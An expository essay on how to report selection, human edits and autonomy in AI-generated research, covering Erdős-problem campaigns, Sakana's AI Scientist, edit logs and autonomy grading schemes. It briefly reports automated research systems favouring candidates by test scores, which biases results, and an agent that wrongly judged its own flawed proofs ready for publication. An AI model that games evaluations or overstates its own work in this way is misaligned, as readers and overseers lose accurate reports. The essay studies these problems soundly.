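Suppose that each try succeeds with probability *p* and that the tries are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the others. Each try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *N* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each try has a 5% chance of success, the chance that 20 tries all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. With 100 tries, it is over 99%. The same calculation applies when the tries are at different problems. A company that gives its model fifty problems, each with a 2% chance of success, also has about a 64% chance of at least one success to announce.

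Someone still has to recognise the successful output, but this adds very little information in the technical sense. Picking one of *N* outputs conveys at most log₂ *N* bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For twenty outputs this is about 4.3 bits, less than one typed character takes up in a computer's memory. A predictable choice conveys less, and always picking the output that the system ranked first conveys nothing.

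Those 4.3 bits can still make a mostly wrong system look reliable. If the selector never makes a mistake, the chance that the published output is correct rises from 5% to 64%. With 100 outputs, the choice conveys at most 6.6 bits, and the published output is almost always correct. The size of a human contribution in bits is therefore a poor measure of its effect. It is also a poor measure of the expertise involved, since a specialist may need weeks to make a choice that takes one keystroke to record.

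Real attempts are seldom independent with equal chances of success. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested models on 68 unsolved conjectures from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 61 of them repeatedly and succeeded in 14 of 192 completed attempts, or about 7%. If every attempt had had the same 7% chance, the model would have solved roughly a dozen conjectures at least once. It solved five, including one in all six attempts and another in all four, while the 172 attempts at the other 56 all failed. Budgets and settings varied between attempts, so this is only a rough comparison, but it shows why an average success rate can exaggerate the benefit of trying again. A report should specify whether "20 attempts" means twenty attempts at one problem or one attempt at each of twenty problems.

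### Seven hundred open problems

The best-documented case of selection in automated mathematics is from December 2025. Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini models, on the 700 problems then marked "Open" on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems. Feng, Trinh and colleagues published the results in January in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) and updated them in March in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026).

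| What remained | Who or what made the selection | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Problems given to the agent | The website's "Open" label | 700 |
| Candidate solutions | Aletheia's own verifier | 212 |
| Candidates judged definitely right or wrong | Human mathematicians | 200 |
| Technically correct solutions | Human mathematicians | 63 |
| Solutions to the intended question | Specialists, some from outside the team | 13 |
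| New autonomous results, by the March account | The same specialists, after searching the literature | 4 |

The agent's verifier, which checks proposed solutions in ordinary mathematical language, reduced the pool by more than two-thirds. Of the 212 candidates left, 12 were too ambiguous for people to judge, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were still fundamentally flawed.

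Fifty of the 63 technically correct solutions answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. Sometimes the website or Erdős's own paper had misstated the problem in a way that made it too easy. More often, a technical term had two accepted meanings, and the agent chose the wrong one because nobody had given it the website's definitions. A proof checker would not have caught these errors, since the proofs were valid.

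Selection took much longer than generation. The agent ran from December 2 to 9, and the first round of human grading lasted until about December 21. Most of these graders were not specialists in the relevant areas, and the team accepted some noisy judgements to quickly narrow the pool to 27 candidates for its experts. The experts then checked whether each solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem, which was the slowest part.

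The same study supports several success rates. Feng and colleagues report 6.5%, because 13 of the 200 judged candidates answered the intended question. Those 13 are 1.9% of the 700 problems, and the four results that were new mathematics are 0.6%. The most flattering figure is 31.5%, the share of judged candidates that were technically correct. All four figures are accurate, but they measure different things. A mathematician with a solution that Aletheia's verifier has passed would want the 6.5%, which estimates the chance that the solution answers the intended question. Someone deciding whether to run the agent on another 700 problems would want the 1.9%, or the 0.6% if they only care about new mathematics. A percentage is therefore of little use without its numerator and denominator.

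The numerator, the number of apparently new results, also changed over time. It was once as high as nine and fell as the team found earlier solutions in the literature. The January abstract gives five. In the March paper, Feng and colleagues moved problem 935 from the partly solved problems to the rediscoveries, which left four, although a later section still lists 935 among the agent's autonomous results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey that uses other data accessed in September, repeats the January figure of five. The survey accurately describes the paper it cites, but that paper was out of date. A selection report should therefore have a date and version number, and each revision should record which results changed category and why.

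The team deserves credit for publishing figures that make its system look weak. It emphasised these figures on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. They are now out of date as a measure of ability, because Aletheia was using a model from November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra has since solved five conjectures that Bloom had selected for their difficulty and interest.

### Verifiers, fixed rules and experts

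A ratio of 13 in 700 would mean something different if software had done all the selecting. The verifier is part of Aletheia, so the step from 700 to 212 is something the agent can do itself, but the later steps needed a team of mathematicians. If a report says only that "the system solved 13 problems", readers will credit the system with the mathematicians' work.

A fixed automatic rule is the easiest kind of selector to report. Adamczewski and Bloom counted a conjecture as solved only if a checking program accepted a Lean proof of exactly the stated conjecture or its negation. People chose the conjectures and wrote the rule, but nobody judged individual outputs. An outsider can run the same check.

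Even under a strict rule, people can disagree about what to count. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an agent on 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, a rate of 2.5%. But some problems had several statements. The nine came from seven problems, only four of which were resolved without qualification.

When a system selects among its own experiments, its selector can introduce errors as well as remove them. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two open-source systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. Machine-learning researchers set aside some test data for a single final evaluation. If they choose among methods by their test results, they select partly for luck on those data.

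Luo and colleagues had two automated research systems carry out projects, then took from each project five candidate experiments that could be clearly ranked by their results. They reversed only the test scores, so that the best candidate on the training and validation data had the worst test score. Both systems tended to favour the candidates with high test scores, so the published result would have been a biased selection even though no person had interfered. An AI auditor looking for this and related faults was right 51% of the time, about as good as guessing, when it had only the finished papers, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

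Many projects mix all these kinds of selection. In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) ran an open-source mathematics agent on about 3,800 open problems from four collections of papers, without human guidance on particular problems. AI models screened the outputs and flagged 485 as promising, and the team estimates that 214 of these solved the problem.

| Source of the problems | Problems | Flagged as promising | Counted as solved | Solved share of all problems |
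|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent preprints in combinatorics and algorithms | 1,600 | 250 | 90 | 5.6% |
| Papers from the STOC 2026 conference | 420 | 41 | 4 | 1.0% |
| Earlier papers from STOC and two similar conferences | 900 | 57 | 40 | 4.4% |
| A combinatorics workshop | 880 | 137 | 80 | 9.1% |

The STOC 2026 problems may have been the hardest, but the 1.0% in the last column could reflect stricter selection more than weaker performance. For STOC 2026, Zámečník and colleagues counted only the four results that they had checked carefully and that the source papers' authors had confirmed, though for two of the four those authors reviewed only the main idea. The counts for the other three collections are estimates, based partly on assessments by AI models. The collections also differed in the model used and in the number of rounds of work allowed per problem.

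The team did not systematically review the roughly 3,300 outputs that the screening had not flagged, and it says some could contain useful results. A report would be wrong to list these unexamined outputs as failures. It would also be wrong to list every solution the verifier rejected in the Erdős study as a failure, because nobody could tell from the rejections how many of those solutions were correct.

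### Hidden denominators

Most announcements of AI results contain much less than this. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint, from a 2026 lecture, that "Successes are announced and failures are not", and call the result "a numerator without a denominator". *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in September that one internal model had resolved more than 100 further open problems. Without the number of problems attempted, the success rate could be 90% or 1%.

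Some success rates cannot be calculated because people select among the outputs before counting begins. *CodeScientist* (2025) describes a system that generates and tests ideas in computer science. Many of its early ideas were near duplicates, used the wrong measures or were too hard to implement, so the researchers went through a large set by hand and picked the first 50 that looked workable. The project led to six discoveries that experts accepted. The researchers acknowledge that, because of their manual selection, they cannot say what proportion of the system's ideas lead to discoveries. A rate based on only the chosen 50 would overstate how well the system generates ideas.

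Abandoned projects are even easier to overlook. In *ScientistTwo* (2026), a selector agent compares all the ideas that worked in experiments and chooses the best one for a paper. If no idea has worked by the last permitted round, the project stops. This is sensible, but anyone who judged the system by its papers would never see the stopped projects. Finding one good idea can take many attempts. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports trying about ten ideas for each success, and cites a more ambitious system that generated about 5,000 ideas and ended up with 21 innovations, or 0.4%.

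Feng and colleagues explain that three of their papers grew out of unexpected successes in a wider effort to test models on research problems, and that the models made no progress by themselves on most of those problems. One of the three papers, a calculation of constants called eigenweights in arithmetic geometry, is their main example of a result obtained without human intervention. Its interaction record contains three questions from a person and three correct answers from Aletheia, which looks like a perfect success rate. But the surrounding paper reports earlier tests in which no model could at first solve a simpler version of the problem.

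The same source gives an example of selection between models. For one step of a paper on a problem from statistical physics, the human authors gave the same prompt to several models and found only Aletheia's answer useful. This is good evidence that Aletheia was better than the others on that prompt, but weaker evidence about how often it gives useful answers, because the authors might have written the same paper around another model if that one had succeeded. Google DeepMind made the same kind of selection on a smaller scale when it picked the better of two runs on a later set of problems.

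One remedy is to record every outcome. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes a project on Banach spaces, a topic in mathematical analysis, whose registry includes failures as well as results. It lists 126 full solutions, 211 partial results, 14 conditional results and 140 cases in which the literature already had the answer. These counts still need careful reading, because one paper can supply several records and several partial results can concern the same target. The project began with 42,483 passages that a program had flagged as signs of an open problem. Dividing 126 by 42,483 gives 0.3%, but that would be a success rate only if each passage were a separate problem that the system had attempted.

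Gusev and Bernal Neira released all their agents' output as it stood on September 25, unedited. This avoids selection before publication but leaves readers to sort through the output. They estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but how far this result applies to the rest depends on how they chose that part.

### What a selection report needs, and how Sakana's papers compare

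A useful report would first say what units were in the pool, how people chose them, and whether they fixed the list before seeing results. It would give the number of attempts per unit and their cost, including earlier runs and attempts with other models. For each stage, it would state how many outputs remained, how many nobody examined, and whether the agent, a fixed rule or a person made the selection. It would also define and date the final count. The numbers would fit in a small diagram, like those medical journals use to show what happened to the patients in a trial.

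Adamczewski and Bloom come close to this standard. They fixed their 68 conjectures in advance and allowed one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. They report further attempts separately, because these raised the total to five only after more than $220,000 of computing, compared with about $20,000 for the main test. They also excluded a striking result from the main test score, GPT-6 Astra's disproof of a conjecture from 1931, because the attempt turned out to have cost $405. OpenAI had not yet published its prices when the attempt was made.

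An older experiment is a harder test of these requirements because people made the selection by hand. In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners submitted three papers by their system, The AI Scientist, to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) reports that reviewers gave one of the three an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's usual threshold for acceptance. The team then withdrew it, as planned for any accepted paper. No person edited the three manuscripts. Today's systems are far more capable, but few later papers describe their selection as fully.

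| Paper | Ideas generated | Experiment attempts | Drafts written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25, shared with the next paper | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise | The same 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

People chose one item from each cell, reducing 161 ideas, 30 experiment attempts and 37 drafts to three of each. For the first paper, they chose among 25 ideas, then 8 attempts, then 24 drafts. That makes 4,800 possible combinations, so their choices conveyed at most about 12 bits of information.

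Yamada and colleagues also state their criteria. The idea had to fit the workshop and be feasible, the code had to run and match the idea, and the draft had to be free of faults such as broken citations and missing figures. They add that they submitted to no other venue, which rules out unreported submissions elsewhere, a common omission. Their counts leave out any trial runs before the final pools, and don't show how many drafts failed each criterion or whether the team set the criteria before seeing the outputs.

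They defend the filtering by saying that it did not change the papers. Without it, they argue, the system would have produced the same three manuscripts along with many others, at a greater total cost. This is right, and it supports the claim that the system could write a paper that passed review, but it does not show how often the system could do so. One acceptance in three submissions is the success rate of the system together with its human selectors. Reviewers never saw the other 34 drafts, so the rate for all 37 is unknown. It was at least 1 in 37, and the faults that people were screening for suggest that it was well below 1 in 3.

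People also shaped the pest-detection paper before selecting its idea. They chose several real-world datasets, including one on pests, and rewrote the prompt to steer the system towards practical subjects such as agriculture and public health. They then looked through 136 ideas for one that suited the pest data. A ratio of 1 in 136 covers only this last step, so an intervention log would need separate entries for the choice of data and the new prompt.

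## How can human edits to the machine's work be recorded?

An edit log records the differences between the machine's draft and the published paper. Without one, readers of the paper cannot tell what people changed. The three manuscripts that Sakana submitted needed no log, because nobody had edited them.

The log starts with a frozen copy of the machine's last draft and of the code behind it. The team does all later work under version control, using software such as Git to store every saved version with its date and the name of whoever saved it. Git also gives each saved version, called a commit, an identifier computed from its contents. At publication, the team releases the frozen copy, the final version and a list of the differences, with the author of each change.

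Version identifiers help readers confirm they are discussing the same text. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed the evidence on ten results that OpenAI announced in August. They tied their conclusions to the August 1 manuscript and to one commit of the public code from August 2. A log of human edits also needs to identify the version the edits started from. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), a paper drafted with Claude, was revised from a private draft that differed from the public version, so its modification records identify that draft. The records also separate approved changes from proposals awaiting a decision.

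Like an intervention log, an edit log needs a column for who prompted each change, in addition to who made it. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes an agent that wrote proofs about an algorithm and revised its paper over several rounds. The agent reviewed its own work, partly by playing the role of scientific referees, and soon judged it worthy of publication. A human reviewer then found that two of the proofs covered only expressions without variables, for no good reason, and that a loophole made one statement trivially true. The agent made the corrections, so a log of who typed each change would attribute them all to the machine, even though the human's review prompted them.

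### Counting changed words

The simplest summary of an edit log is the share of words changed:

share changed = words of the machine's draft that people deleted or replaced ÷ all words in the draft.

Suppose a draft contains this 20-word sentence: "In 40 mice, the drug reduced the number of seizures per week, and the difference was larger at higher doses." One editor changes "reduced" to "increased", which changes 5% of the words and reverses the conclusion. Another editor rewrites the sentence for style: "Forty mice had fewer weekly seizures on the drug, with a bigger drop as doses rose." Only four of the original words remain in the same order, so the share changed is 80%, sixteen times that of the first edit, even though the claims are the same.

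Teams have good reason to compute differences between versions from source files rather than PDFs, because extracting text from a PDF can introduce changes that nobody made. One of the ten OpenAI proofs contains a formula in which a bar over a symbol turns a probability of success into a probability of failure. Text-extraction software dropped the bar, and an early audit reported an error that existed only in the extracted copy. Sienicki and Sienicki record that the objection was withdrawn after someone inspected the typeset manuscript.

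The percentage also depends on which document it describes. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) compared a machine's answers on a form with the version that a professional submitted after working from them. The professional kept 7.9% of the machine's answer text, and that surviving text made up 20.5% of the professional's answers. The figures differ because the machine wrote much more than the professional did. Comparing the full documents would also have been misleading, because 26% of the ten-word sequences in the submitted version came from the blank form.

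How much a draft is changed depends partly on who edits it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers edited abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. On average they changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI-written abstracts, but those with doctorates edited these more heavily. A low share of changed words can therefore mean that the draft was good or that the editor was easily satisfied.

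In code, too, the number of lines changed is a poor measure of how much an edit matters. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports human edits to an agent's Lean code separately from the run that found the theorems. People renamed items, added documentation and reorganised the code, which can alter many lines without changing any result. They also selected the final set of theorems, which may have taken only a few deletions but determined what the code proves. With Lean, unlike with ordinary prose, a program can at least check whether the theorem statements are the same before and after an edit.

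### Recording changes to claims

A claim-level log records what happened to each claim rather than to each word. Someone lists the claims in the frozen draft, such as theorems, numerical results and the conclusions in the abstract. They mark each one as kept, dropped, weakened or strengthened in the published version, and list any new claims as added. In the example of the mice, the one-word edit would appear as a dropped claim and an added claim that contradicts it, and the restyling would not appear.

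MatHarness, the system that studied copper-zinc alloys, kept much of the necessary information. It tagged claims as tentative, validated or rejected and linked them to their evidence. The table rearranges Fei and colleagues' account into a log organized by claim.

| Earlier claim | Final claim | Change | Source of the change | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the molecules leave the zinc roughly where it was | Most drive it below the surface in copper-rich alloys | Dropped and replaced | More accurate calculations | Confirmed that the approximate model was unreliable |
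| The shape of the copper surface reverses the effect of formate, one of the molecules | The effect depends on how much formate is present, and the shape sets the amount at which it reverses | Dropped and replaced | AI auditor | Approved further calculations and the final claim |
| A diagram predicts quantitatively how the surface changes with temperature and pressure | The diagram is only qualitative | Weakened | AI auditor | Approved the final claim |

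The second row was central to the draft. Formate seemed to draw zinc to a flat copper surface but drive it below a stepped one. The AI auditor noticed that the flat surface carried more than twice as much formate as the stepped one. Further calculations showed that small amounts of formate draw zinc to both surfaces.

All these changes came before the final manuscript, which Fei and colleagues printed without editing. An edit log that started from the machine's last draft would therefore be empty, even though the main claim had changed and people had approved the change. When an agent revises its own work under supervision, the team should save unaltered copies of the earlier drafts too.

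The log can also show which claims exist only because a person asked for them. In the project on multi-head attention, the runs that produced the theorems had not produced an explicit counterexample, and the human authors decided to look for one. The agent found an example with 128 bits and, after they asked for smaller ones, found one with ten. The log would list this as a claim added at a person's request and note that the agent did all the searching.

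Claim-level logs require more judgement than word counts. Two readers may disagree about whether a new caveat weakens a claim or clarifies it. A claim can also change between documents. Sienicki and Sienicki, for example, distinguish the statement that Lean checked from the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement that the company advertised. Printing the old and new wording side by side lets readers judge the change for themselves.

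Some authors record such changes in the paper. For *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work*, Ozaki (2026) had Claude Code do most of the work, including designing the tests and writing the first draft. Several conclusions correct earlier ones that Claude drew, either because Claude re-examined them or because Ozaki challenged them. These corrections are documented in the discussion section "rather than silently amended". Software can also keep some of these records. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) describes a writing workflow that classifies claims, tracks revisions and sends claims that need approval to a person.

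### What projects have released

Unlike the MatHarness team, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people write the final versions of all the papers based on Aletheia, starting from its outputs. Like Pennock, they hold that only humans can be accountable for a paper, including for properly crediting earlier work. They also posted the raw prompts and outputs, so readers can compare them with the final versions.

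Counting the words people wrote would badly misrepresent their contribution to these papers. A person wrote the final text of the paper on eigenweights, but Feng and colleagues attribute all its mathematical content to Aletheia. In parts of the paper on a problem from statistical physics, the human authors kept only the AI's statements and devised the proofs themselves. A claim-level log could record where each statement and each proof came from. For the Erdős problems, where people corrected what Feng and colleagues call minor inaccuracies in some solutions, it would also let readers judge whether the inaccuracies were minor.

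Printing a manuscript unedited avoids these difficulties but leaves its faults in place. The MatHarness manuscript refers to a "companion study", which sounds like separate research by somebody else. The phrase is left over from when the project was split into two papers, whose drafts the system later merged. Fei and colleagues explain this outside the manuscript. If they had corrected the phrase and logged the correction, readers would have had the same information and a clearer paper.

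Comparing a machine's proof with the version people edited can show what they contributed, as in OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and mathematicians came to expect that the number grows barely faster than *n*. An internal OpenAI model disproved that conjecture in May 2026. Nine mathematicians then published a shorter version of the proof and described their changes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Both versions construct the points from number fields, which are extensions of the ordinary fractions. The model's argument had to control many prime numbers at once, but Will Sawin, one of the nine, read it and realised that one prime was enough. The group also built its sequence of fields in steps based on the number two,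 where the model had used three. A claim-level log would mark the main theorem as kept and its proof as simplified, and would credit Sawin with the main simplification.

The "AI proof" that Alon and colleagues started from had already been edited. They state in a footnote that the model generated the mathematics in one attempt and that people then refined the exposition using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, outside experts had seen only an edited version of the model's reasoning, not the original output. Smithsonian Magazine likewise reported that OpenAI had published a "rewritten summary" of that reasoning. Readers could therefore compare the edited proof with the version that Alon and colleagues developed from it, but not with the model's original output. Versions of the formal proof are easier to compare,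 because plby's public code repository, *Erdos90*, keeps the model's original Lean proof and the submitted version in separate folders.

Anthropic released detailed transcripts with Claude's paper on the zeta result. According to a changelog entry of August 13, Claude later revised the paper to make the proof clearer and include more history. The entry records who revised the paper and why, but readers would need both versions to check that no claim had changed.

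In some projects, the machine's original and the edited version are in different languages. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) is a readable account of a Lean proof by the AI system Aristotle, and its author worked with ChatGPT to extract the argument from the code. Almost every word is new, so the only useful comparison between the two versions would be of their claims and proof steps.

### Labelling passages by origin

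Segment-level disclosure labels each passage of the final text by how people and AI produced it. Most existing labels are coarser. On the preprint site Hexagon, Anthropic's whole 3-SAT paper is labeled "Primarily AI-generated text". Another label indicates that humans understand "some parts", but readers cannot tell which ones.

Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, would label AI use in passages as small as a single paragraph. The basic scheme has three headings, Form, Generation and Evaluation, and a longer version adds Intent, Control and Traceability. Separate headings are useful because a person may have checked an AI-generated paragraph thoroughly or not at all. Xexéo cites as a precedent guidance from the engineering society IEEE, which asks authors to name the sections containing AI-generated content and describe the level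 of use.

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) comes close to recording human edits. Its statement links Claude's work to particular sections and, in places, to numbered revisions. Claude drafted changes to Section 3.4 and later drafted Section 4 from Mohseni's outline. The wording of a central definition also came from Claude's suggestions, with minor changes. "AI-generated" would be an incomplete label for Section 4, because Mohseni had planned its argument.

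*Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues, 2025) gives as one reason for its position that nobody can accurately specify which parts of a text came from a person and which from a machine. Writers do not note every use of a spelling checker or thesaurus, and as AI becomes part of word processors, the human and machine contributions become too intertwined to separate. The argument covers only writing assistance, in which AI improves the grammar, style or readability of existing text.

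The objection is convincing when an author and a model draft together in a chat window. The author pastes in a paragraph, keeps half of the model's revision, rewrites the rest in a word processor and does the same the next day. After five rounds, one sentence may combine the author's claim with the model's grammar and a phrase that both have altered. The saved chat contains the model's replies but not the edits made between them. Outsiders cannot recover those edits from the text either. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) point out in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* that blended text is often indistinguishable from human writing and that detection software is unreliable.

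This argument is much weaker when the agent's harness saves every version of every file. A program can then trace each line to the commit that introduced it, and a person can look up the prompt behind that commit. Hosseini and colleagues accept that people can distinguish polishing from generating new text, because the tool produces what the user requests. If the harness has saved the request, a reader can often tell which kind of help a passage received, even when the text alone doesn't show it.

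Saved versions don't always show where a change came from. A person can paste in a paragraph from a separate chat and save it under their own name. An agent can write every word of a correction that a person thought of, as happened with the Isabelle proofs. "Mixed" is the accurate label for such passages, with a link to the saved versions and the request that led to the change.

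## What forms of autonomy statement have been proposed for papers?

Edit logs and saved versions can run to thousands of entries, and few readers will open them. Most learn how a result came about from the autonomy statement, the part of a paper where authors say what the AI and people each did. Authors usually write it in their own words, so readers have to compare phrases such as "no human input" and "minimal human intellectual intervention". Since 2025 several groups have proposed standard forms. Authors give percentages in one form and a grade in another. In others, they list exchanges with the AI or describe particular decisions or stages.

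### Percentages for each stage

Agents4Science was an online conference on October 22, 2025 whose organisers, mostly from Stanford University, required every paper to have an AI system as its main author. Almost all journals and conferences refuse to list an AI system as an author, and the organisers thought this encouraged researchers to hide or play down what AI had contributed (Agents4Science website, *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025*, 2025).

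Authors also had to fill in a checklist about the AI's share of the work, with four categories.

| Category | Share of the work |
|---|---|
| A | At least 95% human |
| B | 50–95% human |
| C | 50–95% AI |
| D | At least 95% AI |

Authors chose a lettered category for each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and carrying out the experiments, analysing and interpreting the results, and writing the paper. A form completed as BCDD would mean that people did most of the work on the hypothesis, AI did most of the experimental work, and AI did almost all of the analysis and writing. For one accepted paper, which simulated job markets with language models as the economic agents, the authors chose C or D at every stage.

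*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete. Three language models reviewed the other 253, a human expert read each of the 79 with the best scores, and the committee accepted 48.

| Answers on the checklist | Complete submissions | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
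| At least 95% AI at all four stages | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| At least half AI at all four stages | 56.7% | 55.3% |

Authors can fill in this form in a minute, and the organisers could add up the answers from 253 papers, which they could not have done with free text. The answers also show a plausible pattern, with people more involved in forming hypotheses and designing experiments than in analysis and writing.

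The meaning of a percentage is much less clear for a hypothesis. Suppose a researcher asks an agent for ideas about job markets. The agent proposes thirty in four minutes, and the researcher spends an afternoon choosing one and narrowing it to a single industry. The hypothesis is almost entirely the AI's if measured by the number of ideas proposed, but almost entirely the researcher's if measured by time spent. Someone who thinks the idea and the choice mattered equally would put it at the border between B and C. The researcher could defend any of the four letters, and a reader would not know which measure the researcher had used.

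In *From Formulation to Articulation*, the information theorists Tian and Narayanan (2026) reject percentages of human and AI contribution because time, amount of text, number of proof steps, originality and importance can each give a different figure. The contributions may also depend on each other. A person may simplify a problem so that an AI can prove a lemma (a smaller result used on the way to a theorem), and the lemma may then make the rest of the person's proof possible. If the result needed both contributions, it can't be divided into shares, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a part from its width and a part from its height.

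The checklist also has no stage for checking the work or choosing among outputs. One team complained that many of its AI's references were invented or barely relevant, "requiring substantial human oversight", but the team had to fit that oversight under one of the four headings or leave it out.

The fall from 23.3% to 14.9% is weak evidence for Bianchi and colleagues' view that better papers tended to involve more human help. With 48 accepted papers, the difference amounts to about four papers. If the committee had drawn 48 of the 253 at random, the share would have been 14.9% or lower about one time in ten. On the looser measure (at least half AI at every stage), the difference is less than one paper.

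Even a large difference would not show that human help caused acceptance. Experienced researchers may choose better questions and also intervene more often, in which case their papers would do well for both reasons. Teams that cared more about a project may have spent more time on everything, including the references. Teams also estimated the percentages themselves, for a conference that asked for AI-led work, and some may have rounded up the AI's share more than others. Acceptance is a noisy measure of quality, since one AI reviewer, GPT-5, gave an average score of 2.30 out of 6 and another, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave 4.23.

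Testing whether human help improves papers requires varying the help while keeping the projects the same. Liu and colleagues did this on a small scale in the AutoResearchClaw experiment. The timing and content of the help mattered more than the amount, so a form that covers only the amount would leave out the more important details.

### Grades for autonomy and significance

Feng and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team that ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems, proposed a grading scheme based on the levels engineers use to classify self-driving cars. Their scheme grades autonomy and importance separately, since an agent can work alone on a trivial problem or play a small part in an important one. The autonomy axis has three levels.

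- **H, primarily human.** People produced the core mathematics. The AI did minor or auxiliary work, such as searching the literature or writing routine proofs that the authors could have supplied.
- **C, collaboration.** Both people and AI contributed something essential.
- **A, essentially autonomous.** The AI produced the core mathematics without any essential human intervention.

The significance axis runs from 0 to 4. Feng and colleagues placed their own results on the grid as follows.

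| Significance | H | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: landmark breakthrough | | | |
| 3: major advance | | | |
| 2: publishable research | Robust decision processes; arithmetic volumes | Independent sets; generalisation of Erdős problem 1051 | Eigenweights |
| 1: minor novelty | | | Erdős problem 1051 |
| 0: negligible novelty | | | Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 |

The paper on eigenweights, for example, is graded A2 because people asked the questions and wrote the text, and Aletheia did the mathematics. Problem 1051 has two entries because Aletheia solved the original problem alone, and people and AI then worked together to turn the solution into a more general and interesting theorem. Each grade therefore needs to be tied to a specific result, and a paper with several results may need several grades.

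Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "essential". Feng and colleagues grade some of the Erdős solutions A even though people corrected small inaccuracies in them. If talking to an AI led a mathematician to a key idea or reference, but the AI added no mathematics of its own, they would grade the result H, even if the research would never have happened without the AI. That is reasonable for deciding who deserves credit, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how much mathematics now depends on AI.

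Another problem is that Feng and colleagues grade both H2 papers H on the grounds that the human authors could have supplied the AI's part, which is clear for only one of them. For the paper on arithmetic volumes, the authors already had a proof when an AI system found one they liked better. For the paper on robust decision processes, computer scientists needed a bound from number theory to show that an algorithm was fast. Carlo Pagano, a mathematician and one of Feng's co-authors, proved one that was good enough. Aletheia then found a better bound than any person or other model had managed, and the paper used it. The human authors might have been able to find that bound, but they hadn't, and no record of a project can show what people would have done without the AI.

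Level 2 on the significance axis covers most papers that professional mathematicians write, from very minor to influential. Feng and colleagues kept it this broad because they saw no way to divide it without endless disputes. They warn the public not to read A2 as a sign that AI has reached the level of human mathematicians.

In March 2026 the top two rows were empty, and Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result close to the standard of the five leading mathematics journals. That changed on November 20, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. Feng and colleagues suggest the proofs of Fermat's Last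 Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture as examples of level 4, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly belongs with them.

Its column is less obvious. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which the search began in an easier setting and Alpöge then steered it towards another where two ideas might be combined. Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. If both contributions were essential, the grade is C4.

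Other results from the autumn are candidates for column A. Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm would qualify if the company's claim of "no human input" is accurate. In late November Google Research posted six papers by Cogentic, a system of several cooperating AI agents. According to 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, the accompanying notes describe the system as working from the problem statements with no human mathematician involved. One paper gives a randomised method for factoring whole numbers and proves a limit on its running time without unproven assumptions. Nobody had improved the previous limit of this kind since 1992, so A3 would be a plausible grade.

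In December Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a 1984 prediction about how unique factorisation into primes fails in certain number systems. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) names two AI systems, Cogentic and Aletheia2, and one human collaborator, Pagano. The result looks like a major advance, but knowing only that one person took part is not enough to decide whether to rate its autonomy C or A.

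Strictly speaking, none of these results can be at level 3 yet, because Feng and colleagues define that level partly by publication in one of the five leading journals, and they say peer review in mathematics typically takes more than a year. Level 4 has no publication requirement, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be classified sooner than an ordinary major advance.

The grid's main weakness is that its grades are too broad. Alpöge steered a search, while for the paper on independent sets, two researchers worked out full proofs from an outline that Aletheia had given them. Both projects are graded C, so a reader can't tell from the grade which kind of work people did.

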